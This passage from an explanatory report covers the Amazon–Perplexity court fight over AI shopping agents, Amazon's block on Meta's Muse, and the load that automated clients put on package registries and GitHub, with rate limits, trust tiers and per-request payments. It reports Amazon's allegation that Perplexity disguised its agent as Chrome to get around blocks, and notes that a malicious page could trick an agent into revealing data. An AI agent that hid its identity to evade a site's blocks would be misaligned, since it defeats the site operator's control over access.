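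Each comparison fits only some of the facts. A delivery app deals with a restaurant under the app's own name, whereas a Comet user signs in to an existing Amazon account. But an ordinary browser, unlike Comet, doesn't rely on its maker's servers to decide where to click next. A law could also require agents to identify themselves without letting sites refuse them, but the two companies argue about disclosure and permission together because Amazon would use the identification to block the Assistant.

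Amazon and Perplexity both have money at stake. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Ads are of little use with an agent that goes straight to a charger. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity's own product is worth much less if large shops can refuse it.

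### From the first warning to the injunction

Amazon traces the dispute to 2024, when it says Perplexity agreed to pause shopping by agents. Amazon says Perplexity later restarted the feature and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon warned Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

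Amazon tried to block Perplexity's agent by technical means and sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. When neither worked, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a service that showed people their accounts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it also sent messages through Facebook to promote itself, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. Chesney considered the question before her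 close, but found that Perplexity likewise needed Amazon's permission as well as its customers'.

The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so Perplexity never had to withdraw the Assistant from Amazon.

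Chesney also had to consider the public interest, and found that the public has an interest in preventing unauthorised access to computers. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), a guest post on a law blog, criticises this reasoning as circular. It argues that access was unauthorised because Amazon had forbidden it, so the public interest would always favour whatever a platform preferred. But the post accepts that platforms have real interests to protect.

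### Why the Ninth Circuit held that the customer "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on June 11. According to a news report on Stockopedia, Eric Tung, one of the three judges, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On August 4, the panel rejected the analogy he had described and vacated the injunction.

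To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The law firm Cooley lists these requirements in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges decided the appeal on "accessed" alone, which in an earlier Supreme Court case meant entering a computer system or a part of one. So they had to work out who enters Amazon's system when the Assistant shops there.

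They adopted the description in EFF's brief. When a customer asks for a phone charger, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside that browser, takes a screenshot.
3. It sends the screenshot and the customer's instructions to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back the next step, such as a link to click.
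5. The Assistant clicks the link, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon.

Only the customer's computer connects to Amazon. The customer's password stays on that computer, as does the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a browser that has already signed in. The judges concluded that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers" and so had not accessed them itself.

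The judges held that the user "accesses" Amazon with the Assistant's help, which answers a possible argument by Amazon that Perplexity entered through the Assistant. They reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, a word that covers people and companies but not software, and they considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), they added that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to access by Perplexity.

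This is the weakest step in the ruling. The Assistant may well be a tool, but two parties direct it, since the customer sets the goal and Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. The Software & Information Industry Association later argued that the court had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. It said the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for what its agent does, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports.

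The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of helping. The judges did not think Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution when it passed a law against hacking in 1986.

The judges also had to deal with *Power Ventures*, since a Ninth Circuit panel can't normally overrule the court's earlier decisions. They noted that the 2016 panel had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused mostly on whether it had permission. Power's own systems had also caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies, but only after a site has shown that the operator, not the user, gained access.

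A case about BrandTotal's browser extension was closer in one respect, because the extension, like the Assistant, worked on the user's own machine. It collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and a district court had found that this was not access to Facebook's servers. The Assistant, however, does far more than collect data.

The California claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who gains or causes access, and the judges again took this to be the user. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered its fear that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product abstract, and Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the claimed security risks. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again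 Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' power to set conditions for "potentially destructive AI agents", as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports. The court refused on September 10.

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misdescribing its own servers to the Ninth Circuit, according to Constantin. The ruling depended heavily on how those servers work, so Amazon may be able to revive the hacking claim if it can prove the accusation.

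### What the ruling left open

The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win its claims under two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their decision binds lower federal courts in nine western states, including California and Washington, but courts elsewhere can disagree.

They also said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit found that the data company hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. But LinkedIn later won in the district court on its user agreement, which hiQ had breached by copying profiles and using fake accounts. hiQ eventually accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages, according to Ropes & Gray.

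Amazon's terms are an agreement with its customers, so the simplest way to enforce them is against those customers. The terms allow Amazon to close the accounts of people who use agents in forbidden ways. According to Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the court record shows no sign that Amazon has done this to anyone using the Assistant. A shop has little reason to expel people who are trying to buy something, so it may rarely want to use its strongest contractual right.

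Amazon could argue that Perplexity is liable because it knowingly led customers to break their agreements with Amazon, or because it interfered with Amazon's computers. Both claims come from older tort law and don't depend on criminal law. Amazon may find it hard to show much financial loss, though, because it makes a sale when an agent buys a charger.

Ropes & Gray advises sites to explicitly mention AI-assisted access in their terms. The wording matters, because a ban on all automated access could cover a password manager, while a requirement that agents identify themselves would not affect most existing tools. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warns in a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that if sites added many such restrictions, people could break the law by accident unless they checked the terms of every site they visited.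 But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has made its wishes so clear, and concludes that there is no easy answer.

Sites also remain free to block agents by technical means. The Ninth Circuit refused to help Amazon exclude the Assistant, but it didn't order Amazon to let the Assistant in. The judges had no reason to consider whether competition law might limit a dominant shop's freedom to shut out rivals' agents, or whether disability law might protect a blind customer who depends on an agent.

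It is less clear whether an operator may evade a block. The Supreme Court has compared authorisation under the CFAA to a gate that is either up or down, but has not decided whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password check, or could be a rule in a contract. Wu argues that Amazon's block was a contract term written in code, because it rejected the customer's choice of software and not the customer's password. EFF adds that anyone can open most of Amazon's pages without a password, so there is no gate. The opposing view is that the block was a technical barrier like any other, and Perplexity deliberately went around it. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to settle the question because it had already decided that Perplexity accessed nothing.

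### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon's next dispute was over Muse, a cloud-hosted agent that Meta launched in September 2026 and that can make purchases for its users. Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

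Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself and that it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Amazon also said that Muse scraped data from accounts and showed people products without considering their shopping history. This last complaint is much weaker than the others, because a customer may prefer results that Amazon hasn't personalised.

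Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Users' details go into secure storage, and the agent can use them without seeing them.

Amazon's objection that Meta's service keeps customers' passwords can be true even if, as Meta says, the AI model can't read them. Secure storage protects customers if a malicious page tricks the agent into revealing what it knows, but they must still trust Meta with the password to another company's shop. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

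### How far the ruling reaches Muse

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on where the Assistant runs, and in this respect Muse is almost its opposite.

| | Perplexity's Assistant | Meta's Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In the browser on the customer's computer | On a virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| Whose computer connects to Amazon | The customer's | Meta's |
| Where the Amazon password is kept | On the customer's device | In Meta's secure storage |
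| Amazon's response | Technical blocks, a letter and a lawsuit | A request to Meta, then a block |

Meta therefore can't rely on the finding that helped Perplexity most, that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Muse is still a tool and not a person, but the CFAA also applies to companies, and Meta runs the machine that opens Amazon's pages. The judges expressly left open whether a company's control over its agent could count as access by the company.

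If a court found that Meta does access Amazon, it would have to apply *Power Ventures*. Meta has its users' permission but not Amazon's, and it has declined a direct request to stay away. Power was in much the same position when it ignored Facebook's demand. Meta would therefore have a weaker defence than Perplexity had.

Meta would have some chance, because the danger of turning ordinary shoppers into criminals is the same wherever an agent runs. It could also cite a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision about Rimini Street, a company that used automated tools to download Oracle's support materials for Oracle's licensed customers, though Oracle's terms prohibited this method. The court held that using a forbidden method to take data did not break California's hacking law if the taking itself was generally permitted.

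Wu draws on that decision to propose a different test, based on whom the agent is acting for. An agent that does what its user asked would normally have the user's right of access, whether it ran on a laptop or in a data centre. The operator would lose this protection if it used the visit for its own purposes. Under this test, Muse could buy a charger for a customer, but Meta couldn't use the customer's login to collect prices for a product of its own.

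Wu's test avoids the odd result that the same purchase may be lawful when made from a customer's laptop but hacking when made from a data centre. But it is harder for sites to apply because they can't see what the user asked for. Wu replies that they can examine the requests they receive and obtain the rest of the information in court, but few small shops could afford to go to court.

In the meantime, the ruling gives operators a reason to run agents on their users' own devices. Wilson Sonsini already advises operators not to connect their own computers directly to other companies' sites. Agents on users' devices are also the hardest for a site to recognise and block, so the CFAA is least useful to site owners where blocking is most difficult. It may be more useful against agents that connect from an operator's computers, but site owners can often block those without going to court, as Amazon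 did with Muse.

### European law

The European Union also separates hacking from breach of contract. Its 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally bypass a security measure to enter a system they have no right to enter. According to the directive's preamble, breaking a site's terms of service should not on its own create criminal liability.

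Sites can still enforce their terms in civil courts. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Ryanair's dispute with PR Aviation, a Dutch fare-comparison company. It held that EU database law did not prevent Ryanair from restricting the use of its flight data by contract, even if that law did not protect the data. A European shop could probably make a similar argument against an agent, subject to national contract and consumer law.

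Banks have much less freedom to refuse. Under the second Payment Services Directive, which the EU adopted in 2015, customers may authorise a licensed company to read their payment accounts or start payments for them. The bank must give that company access even without a contract between them, unless the bank has good evidence of fraud or unauthorised access. The company must identify itself to the bank whenever it connects.

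A similar arrangement for shopping would give Amazon the disclosure it wants and Perplexity the access it wants. But the arrangement depends on licences and regulators that shopping agents don't have, and shops have no duty like the one banks have.

### What other businesses have chosen

Most businesses have to decide how to treat agents long before a court can tell them. *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* (Manic, 2026) describes three businesses that chose three different policies in October 2026. Manic says their common problem is an agent that does things for a customer that the customer would not do.

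Some companies have built separate systems for agents. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, offers "Agentic Storefronts", where agents can find products and pay through Shopify's checkout. OpenAI and Stripe have published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets shops sell through agents while remaining the legal seller. Wu takes these as signs that the industry is moving towards negotiated access. A shop that uses such a system can set conditions in advance and doesn't have to guess whether a visitor in an ordinary browser is an agent. But the customer can only use agents that support the system.

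Consumer businesses are under little commercial pressure to decide quickly whether to accept customers' agents. Uber counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week, and DoorDash and Airbnb also reported negligible use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). These counts may miss agents that look like ordinary customers, but a business that turns away the agents it can recognise is probably losing very few sales.

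## The case for limiting and charging by use

People who run shared services at a loss tend to care more about how much a client uses than about what kind of client it is. An agent that downloads the same package 10,000 times a day costs a registry as much as a badly written script that does the same. These operators would therefore set limits for every client and ask the heaviest users to pay, whether or not an agent is involved.

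The case for limiting and charging by use is strongest for services that earn nothing from a visit. Amazon makes a sale when an agent buys a phone charger, but PyPI gives its packages away, and someone has to pay for each download.

### What the registries' figures show

Public registries run mainly on donated servers and bandwidth, and small paid teams and volunteers maintain them. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by a dozen organisations that run or support registries, puts the cost at millions of dollars a year. Most of the donations come from a few donors and don't grow with traffic.

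The Rust Foundation (2026), which supports the Rust programming language and its registry, puts 2025 downloads at close to 10 trillion. OpenSSF expects over 10 trillion in 2026, or more than a billion an hour. The two figures shouldn't be read as a growth rate, because OpenSSF's forecast covers more than 20 registries, while the 2025 total in Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* covers only four.

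Neither figure shows how many downloads agents cause. The evidence of a recent change in publishing is clearer. According to OpenSSF, PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025 and was gaining nearly 900 a day in 2026. At that rate, it would gain about 330,000 in a year. Each package takes up storage and needs checking for malware.

The registries' best-known statistic is that less than 1% of network addresses account for 82% of Maven Central's traffic. It comes from Brian Fox, chief technology officer of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, and *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) reported it in March. Fox had published almost the same figure two years earlier in Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*, where 1% of addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. Traffic was just as concentrated before coding agents became common, so agents can't be the main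 reason for the concentration.

The statistic is also a weaker measure of individual use than it seems. About 80% of Maven Central's traffic comes from the three largest cloud providers. They can send many customers' requests through one address, so a single "heavy user" may be hundreds of companies. A large company may also spread its requests across thousands of addresses. Fox himself says that addresses no longer represent people or even organisations.

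Companies can avoid much of the traffic by running a repository manager, a server that keeps a copy of each package after the first download. If 500 builds a day need the same package, Maven Central then sends it once instead of 500 times. Sonatype sells a repository manager, so it benefits from this advice, but it also offers a free version.

Fox told the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that he had rarely found deliberate abuse. Makers of build and security tools saw that Maven Central was fast, reliable and free, and decided that their tools didn't need to keep copies of what they downloaded. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gets the full benefit and bears almost none of the cost.

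Agents probably make the problem worse. Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors such as Cursor, handled over 100 million downloads a month in September 2025, according to the Eclipse Foundation (2025), the nonprofit that runs it. Monthly downloads were above 300 million by April 2026 and have since passed 600 million. *AWS to Help Fund Open VSX Registry Hosted by Eclipse Foundation* reports that only three engineers supported the registry when it handled around 110 million downloads a month.

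The Eclipse Foundation's *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* estimates that one developer directing dozens of agents can create as much load as twenty or more ordinary users, but it doesn't explain how it reached that number. Agents probably account for a good part of the registry's growth, since several of the editors that rely on Open VSX are built around AI.

On May 6, 2026, the registries announced a joint working group on funding, hosted by the Linux Foundation. The group plans to develop funding models, write standard terms that registries can adopt, share information about attacks and explain the costs to users. OpenSSF wants companies that depend on registries to pay while individuals keep free access. It admits that charging for each download is tempting but does not propose it.

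### GitHub's load

GitHub, where developers store and share code, belongs to Microsoft and doesn't depend on donations. It has struggled with growth all the same.

In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that GitHub was receiving 275 million commits (saved changes to code) a week (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was roughly 14 times the 2025 rate of about 19 million a week, or 1 billion for the year. GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other automated jobs, had been used for 2.1 billion minutes so far that week, about double its 2025 level.

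GitHub started work in October 2025 on a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale, which it attributed mainly to a sharp rise in work by agents since late December.

The 30-fold figure is a target and doesn't measure how much the load has grown. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports data from GitHub showing an increase of about 3.5 times over two years. Commits are only one part of GitHub's work, so they can grow much faster than the total load.

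Agents also don't explain all of GitHub's outages. GitHub's post described two incidents in April. In one, a software error undid changes that developers had already merged, and in the other, a probable botnet attack overloaded the search system. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that GitHub was moving to new data centres at the time, and that its rivals GitLab and Bitbucket had fewer failures though they presumably faced similar growth.

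The evidence became stronger in August, when *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a new peak in traffic had caused "capacity failures" and an outage. In October, *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026) said that growth in writes (requests that change stored code) was straining systems that every project shares.

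Writes are harder to handle than downloads. A nearby server can store a popular package and send it out a million times, but every commit is new. When a developer or an agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project, GitHub may have to check permissions, run tests, update its search index and notify people, and a repository manager can't reduce any of this work.

Since June, GitHub has let maintainers limit pull requests to their projects. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents this as a way to manage the volume of contributions. Maintainers have to read the requests, so the limits protect their time as much as GitHub's computers.

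### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how many requests a client may make in a given time. The simplest kind, the fixed window, counts requests and resets the count at regular intervals. If the limit is 60 a minute, a client can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. The server then gets 120 requests in two seconds, even though the client stayed within the limit.

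The token bucket avoids most of this problem. Each client has an imaginary bucket that holds a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. A request uses up one token, and the service refuses requests while the bucket is empty. When a request arrives, the service works out how many tokens the client has:

```
tokens = min(capacity, tokens left + refill rate × seconds since last request)
```

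If a token bucket holds up to 60 tokens and refills at one token a second, a client that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one a second. It can send at most 60 + *t* requests in any *t* seconds, or 62 in two seconds, but over a long period it averages no more than 60 a minute.

Shopify uses a version called the leaky bucket, which works the other way round. Each request adds marbles to a bucket, the marbles leak out at a steady rate, and the client has to wait when the bucket is full. The two methods allow the same pattern of requests if they have the same capacity and rate.

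A service that refuses a request usually replies with the code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may state how long to wait. If thousands of clients all wait exactly 30 seconds, they will retry at the same moment. Shopify therefore asks developers to make their programs wait longer after each refusal and add a random delay.

Some clients ignore the 429 code and try again. Maven Central blocks these clients, briefly at first but for up to 30 days if the overuse continues for weeks, according to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*.

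Fixed limits don't suit agents well, because an agent may do nothing for an hour and then open 50 pages in ten seconds. Nordic APIs' *How AI Agents Are Changing API Rate Limit Approaches* argues that such bursts can look like an attack, and recommends adaptive limits, which change with a client's past behaviour and the load on the service. A higher burst limit would also allow bursts, without the guesswork about behaviour. With adaptive limits, developers also can't know in advance how many requests their programs may make.

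### What the limit applies to

A service has to decide which requests to count together. Most services start by grouping them by network address, because every request has one and the client doesn't have to do anything.

A limit on requests per IP address can be hardest on operators that make no effort to hide. Suppose a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address. A company that runs a cloud-hosted agent for 1,000 users through 10 addresses can make 600 requests a minute, or 0.6 per user. Someone who spreads a single scraper across 1,000 rented home addresses can make 60,000 requests a minute, 100,000 times as many as each of the agent's users.

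Limits by account remove the advantage of having many addresses. If each of the agent's 1,000 users signs in with their own account, each can make 60 requests a minute. If the operator uses one account for everybody, the users share those 60 requests, which is 0.06 a minute each. Account limits work only if accounts are hard to create in bulk, because otherwise the scraper's owner could open 1,000.

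A service can also set a limit for each operator it recognises, for example by the signature on the operator's requests. It could then give the company with 1,000 users a higher limit than a company with 10, whatever addresses they use. The service would have to rely on the operator to report how many users it has, or estimate the number from the traffic.

These limits count every request equally, although some take far more work than others. Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records of scholarly publications, introduced separate limits for different kinds of request in July 2026, as it explains in *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026). Each second, an anonymous client can look up five single records but run only one search that returns a list.

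Shopify goes further with the API that shop owners' apps use. On a standard plan, each app gets 100 points a second for each shop. By default, fetching an object such as a product uses one point and making a change uses 10, so an app can read 100 products or make 10 changes every second. Shopify deducts the most points a request could use before running it, then returns the difference if the request needs less work. This comes closest to what the registries want, because clients use up their allowance in proportion to the load they cause.

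### What services ask for in return for a higher limit

Many services now have trust tiers, which give clients more access if they pay, identify themselves or behave well. The table shows what six of these services offer. GitHub's figures are the long-standing limits on its main API, and Shopify's row covers bots that read shop pages.

| Service | Lowest tier | How to get more | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
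| Open VSX | Free use, up to 75 requests a second for an organisation | Pay for a subscription | More capacity and guaranteed service |
| Shopify | The strictest limits, for unsigned bots | Sign requests with Web Bot Auth | Higher limits, and a form to apply for more |
| Crossref | 5 single records or 1 list a second | Give a contact email address | 10 single records or 3 lists a second |
| Wikimedia | 500 requests an hour | Log in | 10,000 requests an hour, with exemptions for approved bots |
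| ecosyste.ms | Less consistent response times | Give a contact email address | More consistent response times |
| GitHub | 60 requests an hour from each address | Log in | 5,000 requests an hour |

Of the six, only Open VSX asks for money. The other five want to know who is sending the requests, so in practice limiting by use also requires identification. It usually requires much less than supporters of signed requests want, since an email address is enough for Crossref and ecosyste.ms.

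ecosyste.ms is a small nonprofit service that collects data about open-source packages, and its income no longer covers the cost of answering 40 million requests a day. Its *Rate limiting* reports that its biggest users made nearly 3 million requests each over three days. Only about 90,000 new package versions would have appeared in that time, so each of these users made some 33 requests per new version. They could probably get the same information with far fewer, but ecosyste.ms can't tell them so without an address to write to.

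Crossref doesn't check whether email addresses are real, so a client could invent several, though Crossref may block a client that keeps giving addresses that don't work. It also counts all requests with the same email address together, so a client can't avoid the limit by using many network addresses. This means a group of researchers who all use one default email address can reach the limit even if none of them is trying to avoid it.

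Shopify's limits have applied to bots and agents since May 30, 2026, according to its *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026). Operators don't have to join Cloudflare's programmes to qualify for the higher limits.

In Shopify's separate system for shopping agents, an agent's tier also determines what it may do. According to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an anonymous agent can search for products and fill a basket. An agent that signs its requests can also start the checkout. Only an agent with a Shopify credential and specific permission can complete a purchase. This is sensible because a false order can cost a shop far more than an abandoned basket.

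Rate limits on the lowest tiers vary widely. Crossref lets an anonymous client look up 18,000 single records an hour, 36 times Wikimedia's allowance. If a cloud-hosted agent with 1,000 users called Wikimedia's APIs from one address without identifying itself, each user would get an average of one request every two hours. Any operator of that size has to log in or arrange access with Wikimedia.

### Charging the heaviest users

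Open VSX has gone furthest in charging for downloads. *AWS bets on Open VSX as VS Code's IDE crown shows cracks* (2026) reports that organisations making more than 75 requests a second have needed a subscription since January 2026. The free limit is generous, since a client that stayed just below it all day would make about 6.5 million requests, some 3% of the registry's traffic on its busiest days.

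Paying customers are promised 99.95% availability, and they get credits if the registry falls short. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor as the first customers. These companies sell coding tools that need the registry, so they have more reason to pay for reliability than to donate. Their subscriptions are the best evidence so far that heavy users will pay for a service they used to get free.

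Maven Central has begun to charge companies that publish packages. Sonatype first set limits of 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or seven releases a month, the level of the top 10% of publishers. Publishers that exceed a limit have 30 days to reduce their usage, pay or ask for an exemption. But according to Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits*, those limits "do not translate cleanly into commercial pricing".

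Since October 1, 2026, companies have therefore had to pay to publish any package that supports a commercial product. The charge now depends on commercial purpose rather than use, so a company with one small package pays while a volunteer project with 1,000 files does not. This may still be the fairer way to raise money, since the volunteers have none to pay with, but it is harder to justify by the load each publisher causes.

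### Paying for each request

Subscriptions suit a few large customers who use a service every day. An agent may visit a site only once, so some companies want it to pay on the spot.

Since the 1990s, the web has had a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that a server can return to request payment. The early standards left the method of payment to be defined later, and browsers never adopted one. Two newer systems now use the code.

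Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl in 2025. A site's owner sets a price, and the exchange then works as follows:

1. A crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with the code 402 and the price.
3. If the operator is willing to pay, its crawler repeats the request with a header that accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page, charges the operator and passes the money to the site's owner.

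The operator needs an account with Cloudflare, which uses the signature on each request to work out whom to bill.

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched the same year, works without an account. The server's 402 reply lists the price, the accepted currencies and where to send the money. The agent signs a payment with a digital wallet and attaches it to a second request. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The server checks the payment before sending the page. The user can give the wallet a budget in advance, so the agent doesn't have to ask for approval each time it spends a fraction of a cent.

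Cloudflare also sells a Monetization Gateway that lets site owners take such payments. Cloudflare suggests that a nonprofit with a popular database could block clients that go over their limit unless they pay to continue. A researcher who needs a few hundred records would pay nothing, while a company that wants millions would help cover the cost.

Prices could also change how agents behave. If each of the 1,000 restaurants in Matthew Prince's example charged a tenth of a cent for its menu, the agent would pay $1 to choose a dinner. Many diners wouldn't mind, but an operator that handled a million such requests would pay $1 million a day and have reason to read fewer menus. The restaurants might not welcome that, since they want agents to read them. A charge makes more sense for a recipe site or a newspaper, where the page is the product.

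Charging by use is also difficult for registries because open-source licences let anyone copy and redistribute a package. If a registry charged much for each download, someone would soon offer the same packages elsewhere for free. That would reduce the registry's load but bring in little money, and developers might get their software from copies that nobody checks.

There is little evidence that many sites charge agents for each request. Cloudflare describes how a recipe site could become profitable at a fraction of a cent per visit, but does not say how many sites charge or how much agents have paid them. The idea is plausible and the technology works, but the paying customers who can be named have bought subscriptions.

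### Volunteers and small developers

Limits may restrict the people a service most wants to help. Wikimedia is the clearest case, because its volunteers rely on programs to correct and organise millions of pages and pictures.

Wikimedia had good reason to act. Automated clients accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic in 2025, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Popular articles cost little to send because nearby servers hold copies, but scrapers also fetch obscure pages that must come from the central servers. Wikimedia found that large companies often didn't know how much data they were taking, because several of their teams collected the same data separately. Some operators also evaded its limits.

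In March 2026, *Add support for new global API limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced limits across all of Wikimedia's APIs. About a third of requests were unidentified, and the Wikimedia Foundation wanted to reduce that share. The Foundation exempted bots that a wiki's community had approved and programs running on its own cloud servers.

Volunteers objected almost at once. Some had written their own bots and didn't know how to add the login system the foundation preferred, and getting a bot approved on a large wiki could take a month or more of discussion. They also disliked the suggestion that heavy users could turn to Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's paid service, when volunteers had created the data.

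Piotr Gackowski, who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported that two of the tools he used had effectively stopped working for him. Kinzler (2026), an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, replied that the tools would work again if users logged in or if the tools moved to Wikimedia's servers. He wrote that the foundation didn't want to break the tools but "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers".

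The foundation also said older login methods would still work, with some changes, and that it wasn't asking volunteers to pay. In June, Wikimedia Enterprise raised the free allowance on one of its services from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026).

Kinzler's reply fairly explains why the limits apply to volunteers, but volunteers still have to do the work of meeting them. A company can pay an engineer to spend a week adding a login to its scraper, while a volunteer who maintains a tool in the evenings may abandon it. Exempting programs on Wikimedia's own servers helps more than the other measures, because their developers don't have to prove anything with each request.

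Small operators have had similar trouble with Shopify. PowerMapper's *403 Forbidden or 429 Rate Limited in Shopify* reports that since late July 2026 Shopify's limits have blocked link checkers and the scanners, which PowerMapper sells, that test whether disabled people can use a site. A Shopify reply in *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API* says the company has fixed an error that also blocked ordinary shoppers when they used their baskets, but that some people on VPNs may still have problems.

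Websites sometimes refuse crawlers that sign their requests. In *Third-party Web Bot Auth crawler receives immediate 429s from OCI*, a small operator describes a crawler that Shopify refused immediately when it ran on rented cloud machines. It completed all 28 tasks from a home connection with the same key. The operator had checked that the signature was valid, but couldn't tell whether Shopify had recognised it. If Shopify still gives the IP address more weight than the signature, small operators who rent cloud machines gain little from signing.

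### Whether limits have reduced load

A rate limit reduces what one client can take, but doesn't necessarily reduce the total load. None of the six services in the table appears to have published a comparison of its load before and after introducing its current limits. Wikimedia, for example, has said that it wants fewer unidentified requests, but hasn't said how far their share has fallen since March.

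Two years of throttling do not seem to have spread the use of Maven Central more evenly. In 2024, Sonatype said it would soon start to slow down its heaviest users, yet the busiest 1% of addresses accounted for almost the same share of use in early 2026 as they had before. Fox may have measured the two shares differently, and total traffic might have been much higher without the limits.

One reason may be that the limits were too gentle. Sonatype has found that many organisations ignore short blocks and only investigate or get in touch when longer ones disrupt their work. It applies its limits to the top few percent of traffic and plans to lower the thresholds over time. Where it can, it also counts all of an organisation's traffic together, which makes it harder to avoid a limit by switching addresses.

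Services can also spend less on serving requests without refusing any. Cloudflare reports that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since their last visit. A bot can avoid most of this waste by sending the date of its copy with the request. If the page hasn't changed, the server replies with the code 304, "Not Modified", and doesn't send the page again. Web standards have included this method since the 1990s, but bot operators have little reason to use it when they pay nothing for a full copy.

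## The case for overseeing agents through shared services

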